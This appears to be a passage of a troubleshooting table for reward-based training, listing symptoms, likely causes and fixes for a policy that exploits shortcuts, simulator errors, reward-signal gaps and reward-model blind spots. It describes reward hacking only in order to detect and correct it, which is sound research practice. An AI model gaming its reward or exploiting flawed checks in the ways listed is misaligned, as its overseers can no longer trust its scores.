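| The total reward rises while one signal falls | The weights allow a bad trade, or an easier signal has taken over | Return to a copy from before the fall and check the exchange rates |
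| One signal reaches its maximum while a harder one keeps falling | The policy has found a shortcut | Return to an earlier copy and reward the easy signal only after success |
| Every signal rises but the unrewarded outcome gets worse | The signals miss part of the goal | Watch the highest-scoring episodes, then add or replace a signal |
| The gain disappears in a second simulator | The policy exploits an error in the first | Repair the simulator before training further |
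| The reward jumps and the behaviour changes suddenly | The policy has found a new strategy, which may be an exploit | Pause training until somebody has watched it |
| A few episodes supply most of the reward | A bug or a heavy-tailed error | Inspect those episodes, then fix the bug or cap the signal |
| The average improves but the worst episodes get worse | Good episodes are making up for bad ones | Apply the combination rule to each episode, or limit the worst results |
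| Reward models disagree more as training goes on | The policy has moved beyond the data they learned from | Collect new human ratings of its current behaviour |
| Actions resemble the base policy's but lead to unfamiliar situations | Small changes have accumulated | Penalise the difference in occupancy instead of actions |
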